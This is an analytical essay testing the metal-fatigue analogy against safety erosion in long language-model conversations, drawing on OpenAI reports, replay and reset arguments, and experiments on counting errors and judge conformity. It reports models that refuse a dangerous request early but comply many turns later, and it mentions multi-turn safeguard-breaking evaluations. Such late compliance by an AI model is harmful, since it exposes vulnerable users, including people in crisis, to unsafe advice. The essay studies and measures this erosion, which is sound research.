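# Where the material-fatigue analogy fails for stateless language models

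## Material fatigue and stateless language models

Material fatigue is the start and growth of cracks in a material under repeated loading, often at loads too small to break it the first time. An axle that carries a train safely on its first day can break years later under the same train. Engineers have studied fatigue since the 1830s, first in mining chains and railway axles and later in aircraft, and they can estimate how much repeated loading a part will take before it fails.

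Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often behave worse late in a long conversation than at its start, which superficially resembles material fatigue. A model may refuse a dangerous request in its first reply but comply a hundred messages later, or it may stop following an instruction that it followed earlier. Long-interaction erosion is a decline in safe or instructed behaviour over the course of a long conversation or an agent run, in which a model acts through software tools with little supervision. People sometimes call this decline fatigue, as if the model wore out like metal. A developer who accepts the comparison will look for damage, count turns and set limits on use, much as an engineer does with an axle.

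### How metals fatigue

The loads that cause fatigue are usually well below the yield strength, the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently. A single such load causes no visible change. When the load is repeated, layers of atoms inside the metal's crystal grains slide over one another, and the sliding becomes concentrated in narrow bands. Where these bands meet the surface, they form tiny ridges and grooves. The grooves concentrate stress, and a crack starts there. Many parts skip this stage because they already contain something that concentrates stress, such as a hole, a sharp internal corner or a speck of foreign material from manufacture. Fatigue cracks can grow from defects as small as 10 micrometres.

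Once a crack exists, each further load cycle can lengthen it slightly. Growth is slow at first and follows planes within the crystal. Later the crack turns at right angles to the load and grows faster, often leaving a fine line on the metal with each cycle. When the crack is long enough that the stress at its tip exceeds what the metal can resist, the remaining material breaks all at once.

The break looks sudden because most of the change before it is too small to see. Nineteenth-century engineers believed that axles had crystallised in service, since the broken faces looked brittle. James Alfred Ewing traced fatigue failures to microscopic cracks only in 1903. Because the cracks are in the part itself, an inspector with the right equipment can find one without knowing anything about the loads that produced it, and the part does not heal when left unused.

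### Stress, cycles and Miner's rule

To learn how long a material lasts, engineers use a machine to apply the same load repeatedly to a small sample and count the cycles until it breaks. Each test gives one point on a graph of stress (S) against the number of cycles to failure (N), usually with N on a logarithmic scale. The resulting S–N curve is also called the Wöhler curve, after August Wöhler, a railway engineer who tested axles systematically from the late 1850s. It slopes downwards because a larger load breaks the sample in fewer cycles. The points scatter considerably, even between samples that seem identical, and some samples are still unbroken when the test ends.

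For some metals, including many steels and titanium alloys, the curve flattens out at a stress called the fatigue limit. On the traditional account, no number of cycles below this stress will break the part. In steels, the limit is roughly half the stress that would break the metal in a single pull, though a notch or a rough surface lowers it considerably. Aluminium and copper have no distinct limit and eventually fail even under small loads. Some researchers who have run tests to very high cycle counts doubt that any metal has a true limit.

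A part in service rarely meets one constant load. Miner's rule is the usual way of adding up a mixture. Arvid Palmgren proposed it in 1924 and Milton Miner popularised it in 1945. If a part has gone through *n*ᵢ cycles at load level *i*, and *N*ᵢ cycles at that level alone would break it, the rule predicts failure when

*n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + … + *n*ₖ/*N*ₖ = 1

Each fraction is the share of the part's life used up at one load level. For example, a part might last 1,000,000 cycles at load A and 100,000 at the heavier load B. If it goes through 500,000 cycles at A and 50,000 at B, it uses half its life at each load. The fractions sum to 1, so the rule predicts failure. One cycle at B uses as much life as ten at A. A load below the fatigue limit uses none, since *N* for that load is infinite.

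The sum does not depend on the order of the loads, but the order affects real metals. In some cases, light loads followed by heavy ones do more damage than the rule predicts. An early heavy load can compress the metal around a crack tip, which slows the crack's later growth. The rule also gives a single figure, although results from real samples vary. Engineers still use it, with safety margins, because it reduces a complicated history to a short sum. The sum makes sense only if every damaging cycle leaves a lasting change in the part and that change does not depend on earlier cycles.

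### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, which are numbers adjusted repeatedly during training, determine how it responds to a given input. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the same ones produce replies to the first and last users of the day.

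The system generates a reply one token at a time. It runs the model on the text so far to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the reply. Because sampling is random, the same text can lead to a refusal on one occasion and compliance on another, even though the model has not changed.

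The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output, including earlier turns, instructions from the developer or the user, and any hidden reasoning that the system keeps. The model appears to remember the conversation because the chat application sends it the transcript again with each new message. At the fiftieth turn, the model receives the previous forty-nine exchanges along with the new message, unless the application has cut or summarised some of them to save space. If exchanges average 300 tokens, the input grows from a few hundred tokens at the start to about 30,000 by the hundredth turn.

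To avoid reprocessing the whole transcript at every turn, most systems cache the intermediate results that the model has already computed for earlier tokens. The cache grows with the conversation, but its contents follow from the weights and the tokens, so it isn't a private memory that accumulates information missing from the context. If an operator deletes the cache and runs the transcript through the model again, the model computes the same values, apart from small rounding differences.

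A stateless model is a model with fixed weights whose outputs depend only on the current context and sampling. Earlier calls can affect an output only through that context. The weights and the context determine the probability of each next token. There is no separate input for how many messages the model has already answered, how long it has been running, or how unpleasant the earlier conversations were.

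A reset means starting again with a context that contains nothing from the earlier conversation. Deleting the last few messages is therefore not a reset, and neither is replacing a long conversation with a summary of it. Opening a new chat window is a reset only if the product adds nothing from the old chat to the new one. Some products do add something, because a service can have a memory even when the model it uses is stateless.

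### The analogy as a mapping

The comparison with metal treats the model as the specimen, a turn as a load cycle and erosion as damage. The other entries in the table follow from these three.

| Fatigue in metals | Long conversations |
|---|---|
| Specimen | Model |
| Load cycle | Turn (a user's message and the reply) |
| Size of the load | How hard the message pushes against the model's training or instructions |
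| Damage | Long-interaction erosion |
| Fracture | First unsafe reply, or first reply that breaks an instruction |
| Cycles to failure | Turns before that reply |

The analogy appeals partly because fatigue explains how a component can fail under a load it has already survived. Similarly, a model may refuse a request at the second turn of a long conversation but comply at the eightieth when the wording is much the same, and nothing in the request explains the difference. Researchers have also measured a decline with length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), for instance, followed conversations for 101 turns and found that safety kept falling after the early turns.

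If turns were load cycles, developers could also use the tools of fatigue analysis. They could measure how many turns of mild pressure and how many of strong pressure a model withstands, plot the two as points on an S–N curve, and use Miner's rule to set a limit on mixed conversations. To use invented numbers, a model that lasted 100 mild turns or 10 strong ones would be expected to fail after 50 mild and 5 strong. The method would be convenient if it worked, because product teams could write a turn budget into a specification.

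People used the word "fatigue" of themselves long before engineers applied it to iron. Jean-Victor Poncelet described metals as "tired" in lectures at the military school in Metz in 1839. Some research on language models has gone back to the human sense. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes a Fatigue Index computed from signals inside a model as it writes. It presents "cognitive fatigue" as a deliberate analogy and makes no claim about experience in models. *Chatsparent* (2026), an interactive demonstration, uses the same vocabulary for a gauge that shows the risk of degradation while a model writes an answer.

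Sleep relieves a person's fatigue, but an axle cracked by metal fatigue does not recover. Someone who calls a chatbot "fatigued" may therefore be predicting either that a pause will help or that the damage is permanent.

### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

OpenAI published the post *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

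The phrase about safety training resembles the language of wear. Taken literally, it places the loss in the weights, which are what training produces. But the example describes only the model's replies at two points in a conversation. OpenAI gave no failure rate, typical conversation length at which problems begin, or mechanism, and it hedged the claim with "sometimes" and "may". The post is good evidence that the company had seen erosion in its own product, but weak evidence about the cause.

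In the same passage, the company also said it was looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. This is nearly the opposite problem, because too little of the first conversation may reach the second.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were likely to produce failures. The company estimated that its latest models stayed above 95 per cent reliability in longer conversations. It added that, when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the safety of the October version of GPT-5 held up better as conversations grew longer. OpenAI made this estimate using its own test, and cautioned that error rates on such deliberately hard material do not represent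 ordinary traffic. Still, the estimate suggests that further training and other changes can reduce erosion considerably within a few months.

The design of these tests matters for the fatigue comparison. OpenAI explained in its system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety document published with a model) that its offline evaluations typically use very long conversations whose earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models. The tested model therefore receives a long text and a bad example together, and a poor score could come from the length, the example or both. The model has also not been through the earlier turns, which other models wrote and which it receives for the first time as text.

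In 2026 OpenAI's account of the problem moved further from wear. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, mentions new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but gives no results. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases involving harm to others. The post does not give the rates before and after, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear. It attributes the difficulty to requests that may look harmless alone but mean something else given what the user wrote earlier, and says OpenAI trained the model to make that connection. On this account, the long conversation contains evidence that the model fails to use. The post also says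 ChatGPT can carry short safety notes from one chat to another for a limited time, so in those cases a new chat is not a reset in the sense defined above.

A third description, of agents, comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Engineers can extend a steel bar's life with better steel or a smoother surface, but they can't train it to tolerate more cycles the way developers can train a model to remember instructions.

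The newest figures are second-hand, from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. It reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. Because these percentages count responses, the share of conversations with at least one failure could be much higher. OpenAI's safety documents now regularly cover long exchanges. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, has separate sections on attempts to break a model's safeguards over several turns and on mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users.

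### Questions the mapping raises

These statements establish that erosion happens and that developers can reduce it. They do not test the comparison with metal, but each line of the mapping can be tested separately.

If the model is the specimen, a long conversation should leave a change in it that an inspector could find without seeing the transcript. If no such change remains after a reset, it is unclear what "cumulative" refers to when people say that the effects of a long conversation are cumulative. It is then also unclear whether the contributions of separate turns can be added, as Miner's rule adds fractions of a life. The order of the turns may matter a little, as it does in metal, or so much that a sum is useless.

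Longer conversations would contain more failures even if the risk at each turn stayed constant, because they give a model more occasions to fail. A higher number of failures in longer conversations therefore doesn't establish that the risk per turn rises. If it does rise, the cause could be the number of turns, or it could be that the input by then is unlike most of the model's training data.

Products that save notes between chats, and companies that train new models on old conversations, complicate the answers because something may then outlast the conversation. Testing raises a practical question too. An engineer learns the life of a part by running it until it breaks. Anyone testing a language model before release has to decide whether it needs the same treatment, turn by turn from the beginning, or whether it is enough to give a fresh copy the transcript of a long conversation and see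 what it writes next.

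## Whether anything in the model stays damaged after a reset

If a long conversation damages a model the way repeated loading damages an axle, the damage should outlast the conversation. In a product that carries nothing over between chats, a user can check for damage by opening a new chat, which uses the same weights, and repeating a request that the model refused at turn 1 of the old chat and granted at turn 100.

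### The argument from reset

The case against damage has three premises:

1. Fatigue damage stays in the metal when the load is removed.
2. In a stateless model, only the context differs between turn 1 and turn 100.
3. A reset removes the added text, and the original behaviour returns.

It follows that the long conversation did not damage the model in the sense in which engineers use the word.

A model with weights *θ* and context *c* gives a reply *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *c*, *θ*). At turn 1 it samples from *p*(*y* | *c*₁, *θ*), and at turn 100 from *p*(*y* | *c*₁₀₀, *θ*). A reset restores *c*₁ and therefore the original probabilities. A model that refused a request 98 times in 100 before the long conversation should refuse it about 98 times in 100 afterwards, so one compliant reply in a new chat would not be evidence of damage.

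If a model's earlier behaviour returns after a reset that leaves its weights unchanged, there was no damage in the model to repair. Recovery alone would not prove this, since repairs can also restore a damaged object.

The claims about context and reset are true of a stateless model by definition, so the open question is whether real systems are stateless. An operator can check whether the weights have changed by comparing checksums from before and after a conversation. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. A memory fault that altered a stored weight would be real damage, lasting until the operator reloaded the file. But such a fault has nothing to do with what a user wrote, and it would affect people at their first turn as much as at their hundredth.

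Erosion can still cause harm even if a reset removes it. A model that gives dangerous advice at turn 100 is unsafe at that point, even if it would answer safely in a new chat, and the user may have no reason to start one. Pausing the conversation does not help either. If a user closes the laptop and resumes the next morning, the application sends the same transcript it would have sent the night before.

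### Replaying a transcript

Transcript replay is the converse of a reset. It gives a fresh instance (a newly started copy of the model) the full context of an earlier conversation and samples what it does next. Given the same context, an instance that started a minute ago computes the same function as one that produced every reply in a hundred-turn conversation, so both are equally likely to give an unsafe reply. Large services often spread the messages of one chat over several machines, so the hundredth reply may come from hardware that handled none of the other ninety-nine.

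In steel, by contrast, a complete record of the loads on an old bar has no effect on a new one. An engineer can use the record to estimate how much life the old bar has left, or to apply the same loads to a new bar, but the new bar will crack differently.

A tester can write ninety-nine turns of a conversation by hand, or take them from a different model as OpenAI does in its offline tests, and the model being tested will continue from them even though it produced none of them.

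Most chatbots use a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. Formally, the hidden state at position *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t* (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The calculation is the same whether those tokens arrived over three weeks or all at once.

### What a faithful replay has to include

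The transcript on a user's screen may leave out part of the context, such as search results, the date or the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns. At turn 60, a model might conclude in its reasoning that the user is a nurse but not say so in its reply. If that reasoning stays in the context, it can affect the answer to a question about drug doses at turn 90. A replay without it might produce a refusal where the original produced an answer, and an observer could mistake the difference for wear in the older instance. If the service discards reasoning after each turn, the replay has to discard it too.

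Even an exact copy of the context may not give exactly the same numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the total. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis associated with Thinking Machines, an AI company, according to which identical prompts often get different outputs from the same service mainly because the server's load changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software carries out its sums. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks next when two are almost equally probable, and everything after that token may then differ.

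Caching complicates this slightly. Servers fill the cache turn by turn, under the load at the time, whereas a replay may compute everything in one pass, so the cached values can differ slightly from the recomputed ones. These differences reflect other people's traffic rather than how demanding the conversation was, and they disappear when the cache is cleared. There is no reason to expect them to make unsafe replies more likely.

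Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured how much repeated runs differ. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, a 400-step bookkeeping task and always took the most probable next token so that sampling added no variation. He ran five episodes three times each, unloading the model from memory before every run, and the number of errors did not vary across 6,000 steps. When he ran episodes one after another without unloading, three episodes repeated four times each differed by at most one error in 4,800 steps.

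The runs without unloading are the closer test of wear, because the same loaded copy keeps working. A model that wore out would make more errors from one run to the next, but the error counts differed by at most one, so any such increase was small. Serval does not identify what causes the remaining variation, which may come from the software that serves the model. Before a later experiment on the same machine, he repeated some of the original runs and got the same number of errors in each, although the model had by then completed dozens of long episodes.

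### Metals that recover

Fatigue damage in metal can sometimes be reversed. Engineers can undo some of the early changes from repeated loading by annealing the metal, which means heating it and letting it cool slowly so that its atoms settle into a more orderly arrangement. Annealing does not normally close an open crack, but cracks can close under special conditions. Barr, Duong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Autonomous healing of fatigue cracks via cold welding* that fatigue cracks in pure metals had healed without any outside repair.

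The group made the discovery by accident while pulling repeatedly on a platinum film inside an electron microscope to see how the boundaries between its crystal grains moved. According to slides by Barr, Duong and colleagues (2022), *Fatigue-crack Healing in Pure Nanocrystalline Pt Enabled by Boundary Evolution*, the film was about 50 nanometres thick and the machine pulled on it 200 times a second. Between roughly 604,000 and 684,000 cycles, a crack changed direction, stopped at a grain boundary and then became shorter. Brad Boyce, who led the work, said in Physics World's *Fatigue generated cracks fuse back together in metals* that cracks had only ever been expected to grow.

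The film was under tension throughout, and the smallest load in each cycle was about three-quarters of the largest, so it was not obvious what had pushed the sides of the crack together. The researchers' explanation is that a nearby grain boundary moved and squeezed the metal locally. The two clean surfaces then bonded on contact, a process known as cold welding.

The slides list ten conditions that may have helped the crack heal. The film was extremely thin, the microscope's vacuum kept oxygen away, and platinum resists oxidation. The crack crossed only a few grains and grew by far less than a trillionth of a metre per cycle. The group asked whether the healing was a fluke. Similar observations in copper suggested that healing is not unusual in metals with such tiny grains, at least inside an electron microscope.

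Boyce cautions in Sandia National Laboratories' *'Stunning' discovery* (2023) that nobody knows whether conventional metals in air can heal themselves in the same way. Gasparini's *Self-Healing Metal Observed* reports physicist Reinhard Pippan's view that air would oxidise the edges of a crack, which in theory should stop it from healing, though a crack sealed inside the metal might avoid oxidation. Wang, Xu and colleagues watched tiny pores and cracks in silver repair themselves at room temperature, but they describe such self-repair as extremely rare in solid metals.

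So fatigue damage does not always stay. A more accurate premise is that it stays until some physical process in the metal repairs it, and removing the load is not such a process. In the platinum film, the crack healed while the machine was still pulling.

The argument from reset still holds after this correction because a reset repairs nothing. Healing rearranges a metal's atoms, and a healed part differs from a new one. According to Gasparini, the healed cracks did not reopen, later cracks took other paths, and Boyce suspects that the metal around a closed crack had become more resistant to fatigue. A reset changes none of the model's weights, so it leaves the model neither weaker nor stronger, and it works as well after 5,000 turns as after five. The model would differ even from a steel that could heal in open air, because the model has nothing to heal.

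### Context as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with different weights. This seems to conflict with the claim that conversations leave the weights unchanged, since every message could be described as altering the model, at least while the conversation lasts.

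A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small neural network whose first step multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for the current token on its own, and *a*′ its output for the same token when the context comes with it. With the context present, the first step of the network gives *Wa*′. The network would get the same result from *a* alone if *W* changed by

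Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

because (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa* + *W*(*a*′ − *a*) = *Wa*′. Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖ is its length. Many other changes to *W* would also work, but this is the smallest. Dherin and colleagues derived a fuller version for several blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on a simple statistical task. The two calculations differed by only about one millionth.

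An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows why this is not lasting damage. Let *W* be 2. For one token, suppose *a* is 1 without the context and *a*′ is 1.5 with it. The result with the context is 2 × 1.5 = 3, and raising *W* from 2 to 3 gives the same result without it. For the next token, suppose *a* is 2 and *a*′ is 2.2. The result with the context is 2 × 2.2 = 4.4, and matching it without the context requires a *W* of 2.2. The hypothetical change to *W* is different for every token, so no single altered *W* can reproduce the effect of the conversation. If the user deletes the context, *a*′ equals *a* and the formula gives a change of zero. The stored value of *W* is 2 throughout.

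Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the hardware never carries it out. It is another way of describing what the context does, just as an accountant can describe a discount as a temporary change in the price list. The update also need not grow like a crack. In their tests on the statistical task, each further example in the context changed the implicit weights less than the one before. This pattern may not hold in a real conversation, which is far more varied than a list of similar examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the algebra to other positions in the text and other blocks, but leaves models trained on language for later work.

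An operator could deliberately make the temporary change permanent. Dherin and colleagues also computed a fixed "thought patch", a single change to the weights that approximates the effect of one context on many different tokens. In a one-layer model, the approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens, up to 100. If an operator saved such a patch, the effect of the conversation would survive a reset, but only because the operator had edited the model, much as a company does when it retrains one on old conversations.

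### Internal states that drift

Someone who suspects damage might look at what happens inside the model during a conversation instead of at its weights. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning published in 2026, does this with three measurements at each token the model writes:

- **Attention to the prompt:** the share of attention that the model's last layer gives to the opening tokens of the prompt, up to 64 of them.
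- **Drift:** the distance between the current hidden state and the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
- **Entropy:** how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* turns each measurement into a penalty between 0 and 1 and combines them:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

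The attention penalty is 1 minus the share of attention. The drift penalty grows in proportion to the distance until it reaches a cap. The entropy penalty is zero while entropy lies between 3.8 and 5.0 and rises outside that range, since a model can be too certain or too uncertain of its next word. The researchers chose the weightings in advance because they judged that attention to the prompt matters most for following instructions.

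The paper compares nine models with 1 to 13 billion weights and reports most of its other tests on a further model, OPT-2.7B. Across 27,405 generated texts, a higher index was associated with more repetitive writing, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 on three sets of questions. This is partly because the index includes entropy, which tends to be low in repetitive text. The paper recommends using the index to detect repetition and warns against using it as a general measure of safety.

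The index does not behave like a measure of wear. It jumped within the first five tokens of output and then rose slowly, and no output was longer than 120 tokens, about a paragraph. With a 192-token prompt, attention to the opening stayed much higher than it did when the researchers lengthened the prompt to 1,446 tokens with neutral filler. With the longer prompt, attention to the opening was close to zero from the first token the model wrote, so by this measure the model was already fatigued when it began writing.

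This happens partly because a model's attention always adds up to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each part. If a model spread its attention evenly, the first 64 tokens would get a third of it in a text of 192 tokens and about 4 per cent in a text of 1,446. Real attention is uneven, but its total is still 1.

One of the nine models, Llama-2-13B-Chat, began repeating stock refusals, which the paper calls a form of "safety fatigue". Developers worry about the opposite problem, in which a model gradually stops refusing. A single index that rises in both cases cannot show whether a conversation is becoming dangerous.

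The drift is real, but it does not show that the model itself has changed. The hidden state, attention shares and entropy at each token depend only on the weights and the text so far. The paper reports no test in which a fresh copy received the same text, but if the model is stateless, the copy would show the same drift and the same index, apart from rounding.

Research on recovering text from hidden states shows a closer link between the two. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost never lead to the same final hidden state in standard decoder-only transformers. They found no two texts that did in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from the hidden states by trying possible first tokens until one reproduces the first state, then repeating this for each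 later token.

An inspector who examined a model mid-conversation would therefore find an unusual internal state, but it would in effect be the transcript in another form. An inspector who examines a cracked axle learns something the load record alone could not settle, such as where that axle cracked. The result also makes some drift unavoidable, because if every different text gives a different state, the state must change whenever the model adds a word, whether the answer is good or bad.

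The proof treats numbers as exact, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that heavy rounding of a model's numbers can make two different texts produce the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to output probabilities, repeats the caution about limited precision. The argument from reset requires only that the same text give the same state, so it would hold even if two different texts shared a state.

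### Errors that persist through the text

The most detailed evidence on where a persistent fault lies comes from Serval's bookkeeping task. The model receives the rules once, in French, and then one record per message. Each record contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model must answer with a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Each step is easy on its own. The model's answers, right or wrong, stay in its context. Serval scored each part of an answer separately over 20 episodes, then repeated the experiment on a second machine.

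The model became worse at recognising duplicates, but the other parts showed no clear decline. Among episodes with no earlier duplicate error, the rate of these errors rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. The error rate for copying codes and adding numbers stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step on the first machine, although the data cannot exclude a moderate rise.

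That nearly sixfold rise may reflect harder cases in the late steps rather than wear. A repeat after 150 or 300 steps cannot occur early in an episode, and the model missed 28 of the 160 such repeats that came after step 200. At distances of 5 and 40 steps, which occurred throughout, it missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. These numbers are small, but they show no sign that the same task became harder with use.

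The other late errors were false alarms, in which the model flagged a new code as a duplicate. This happened once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. In the later steps, the context held many more codes that the model could confuse with a new one. Serval notes that his design cannot separate the effects of time, length and the number of stored codes. But time can affect a stateless model only through the text in its context, so none of these explanations requires a change in the model.

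In a follow-up experiment, Serval changed the count in the model's latest answer to 10 more than the true value, at the first suitable step from step 100 onwards, and let the episode continue. In all 20 episodes, the model kept counting from the false number and was still wrong by 10 about twenty steps later. In a second set of runs, he made the same change but put a short line with the correct count before each later message. The model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually after one step and never after more than two.

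In the first set of runs, changing one number in the text caused a model that had counted perfectly for a hundred steps to go wrong and stay wrong. Adding the right number ended the fault. Without the transcript, the fault would look like permanent damage. An axle differs from the model in this respect, because changing its maintenance log can neither crack it nor mend it.

It is unclear from this result how the model counts. It may treat its last answer as authoritative or just continue a pattern, and the task did ask it to carry the count forward. More generally, models tend to make more errors when their own errors are in the context, which is known as self-conditioning. This raises the question of whether such effects build up.

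Adding correct text also fixes errors less reliably than removing bad text. In another experiment, Serval put an irrelevant passage before every message, which led to counting errors in 15 of 20 episodes. A reminder of the true count before each message prevented all of these errors. With only a single reminder after the first error, five of the 15 episodes with errors never returned to the true count, and four recovered but later went wrong again. The old wrong answers were still in the context, where the model could continue from them. A fault of this kind can resist correction for a long time without being in the weights.

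The evidence comes from one artificial task and one small family of models, far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. Serval ran a compressed version of the model with its hidden reasoning switched off and did not test safety. The rates may not carry over to other models, and a 32-billion-weight model in the same family made a few counting errors that the 8-billion-weight version did not. The method is more useful than the rates because it shows that an error can appear, persist and disappear as someone edits the text.

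### Elastic strain as a closer comparison

Elastic strain, the temporary stretching of a material under load, fits these facts better than fatigue does. A spring stretches when someone hangs a weight on it and returns to its original length when the weight comes off. In this analogy, the context is the weight, the change in behaviour is the stretch, and a reset removes the weight. Replaying the context is like hanging the same weight on a new spring of the same kind, which stretches just as far.

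Metal returns to almost exactly its original length after a small load, but slip inside it can leave a microscopic change, which is how fatigue begins. A stateless model's weights keep no such change, so in this respect the model is closer to the ideal of complete recovery than metal is.

The comparison fails because text has no single measure of size that works like weight on a spring. In the simple elastic case, twice the weight gives twice the stretch, and adding weight never makes the spring shorter. In Serval's experiment with irrelevant passages, a reminder of the correct count added about 17 tokens to a prompt of more than 6,600, yet its content reduced the share of answers with a wrong count from 37 per cent to zero.

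The order of the sentences in a prompt can also change the reply. For example, the effect of "ignore the previous instruction" depends on which instruction comes before it. A spring holding two weights, by contrast, stretches to the same final length whichever weight is hung first.

A model also differs from a spring in that each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, while stretching a spring doesn't change the weight on its hook. If the model writes a wrong count at step 101, that count is in its context at step 102.

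## What "cumulative" means, and whether repeated exposure adds up

Because each reply joins the context for the next one, the effects of a conversation can build up while the weights stay the same. Someone who calls these effects cumulative may mean any of four things:

1. The text accumulates. Every turn makes the context longer.
2. The effect grows with exposure. Fifty messages of one kind change the model's behaviour more than five do.
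3. Earlier errors make later errors likelier. This is self-conditioning.
4. The system stores damage that the text does not record.

Metal fatigue requires stored damage. More load cycles bring a part closer to breaking, and a long crack usually grows faster than a short one. The second effect is similar to self-conditioning, where a model's mistakes lead to further mistakes. But both effects depend on the crack stored in the metal, so a model whose performance declines with exposure, or whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, does not necessarily suffer from fatigue.

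A stateless model keeps nothing outside its context, so it can show only the first three. Any effect that builds up must do so through the text, so researchers can study it by editing the text. They can add more turns of the same kind to test for growth with exposure, or keep the number of turns the same and replace the model's right answers with wrong ones to test for self-conditioning. The two effects need not occur together. A user could push politely a hundred times before the model made any mistake, and a single mistake at turn 2 could affect turn 3. Exposure can also help, which is why developers put worked examples in prompts.

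### Verdicts after five turns and after fifty

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, directly tested whether the effect grows with exposure. Companies use language models to judge code, comments and exam answers, often running many items through one conversation because it costs less. Temkit tested whether a run of one-sided verdicts changes the next verdict.

The experiment used 12 models from five providers and three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. The models judged 63 test items, first with no history and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with the answers already filled in. In the one-sided histories, 90 per cent of the earlier answers were the same, either "no" or "yes". Balanced histories had equal numbers of each. The earlier answers were accurate, with bad code rejected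 and good code approved. With ten repeats of each condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

The histories shifted the answers by about 11 percentage points when they were mostly "no", 10 when they were balanced and 5 when they were mostly "yes". Temkit's overall figure is about 5 points because shifts with opposite signs cancel out. The model's most common answer changed in 15 per cent of the combinations of model, item and history. The effect was more than twice as strong on the items where a model's answers varied most without any history.

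The number of turns made almost no difference. A line fitted to all the results changed by less than 0.2 percentage points between 5 and 50 turns, which is indistinguishable from zero. The mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories showed no clear trend. Balanced histories had a very slightly larger effect when they were longer.

Under Miner's rule, by contrast, each one-sided turn would use up a fixed share of a model's resistance, so fifty turns would use up ten times as much as five. A part at half its life still carries its load, so a flat curve from a single pairing of model and item could come just before a break. But Temkit tested hundreds of pairings, and parts vary in how long they last. If resistance were running out, more pairings would have given way by fifty turns than by five, and the average would have risen.

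The flat curve starts at five turns, the shortest history Temkit tried, so the effect may have grown between the first turn and the fifth. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, also kept changing after the fifth turn. Its probability of beginning its answer to the code questions with "yes" rose between 5 turns and 50, by 4 percentage points after mostly "no" histories and by 13 after mostly "yes" ones. GPT-4.1 Nano, the only other model that Temkit tested this way, showed little or no such growth.

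The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit describes the histories as pushing models towards "no", but it reports a negative score after a mostly "no" history, which by its own formula means that the model answered "no" less often. The probability test fits the formula better than the description, because "yes" became more likely in both models after every one-sided history, including the mostly "no" ones. The finding that five turns do as much as fifty does not depend on the direction of the shift, but the claim that models conform to the majority of their earlier answers does.

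Qwen3 4B also shifted in the opposite direction to most of the other models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies a smaller case, in which the context holds a single earlier "yes" or "no" and the model then answers a different question. A fixed adjustment to the models' internal states pushed the second answer the opposite way for at most 21 per cent of questions in three base models, which have had no chat training, but for 96 per cent in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The same earlier answer may therefore push two models in opposite directions, unlike a load cycle, which does not damage one steel bar and strengthen another.

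### Whether the order of the turns matters

Miner's rule gives the same sum whatever the order of the loads, and Temkit reports that order made similarly little difference in models. In its test, two models judged code after 50 earlier turns, five one-sided and 45 balanced. The one-sided turns came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Temkit concludes that any five one-sided turns are enough, wherever they appear.

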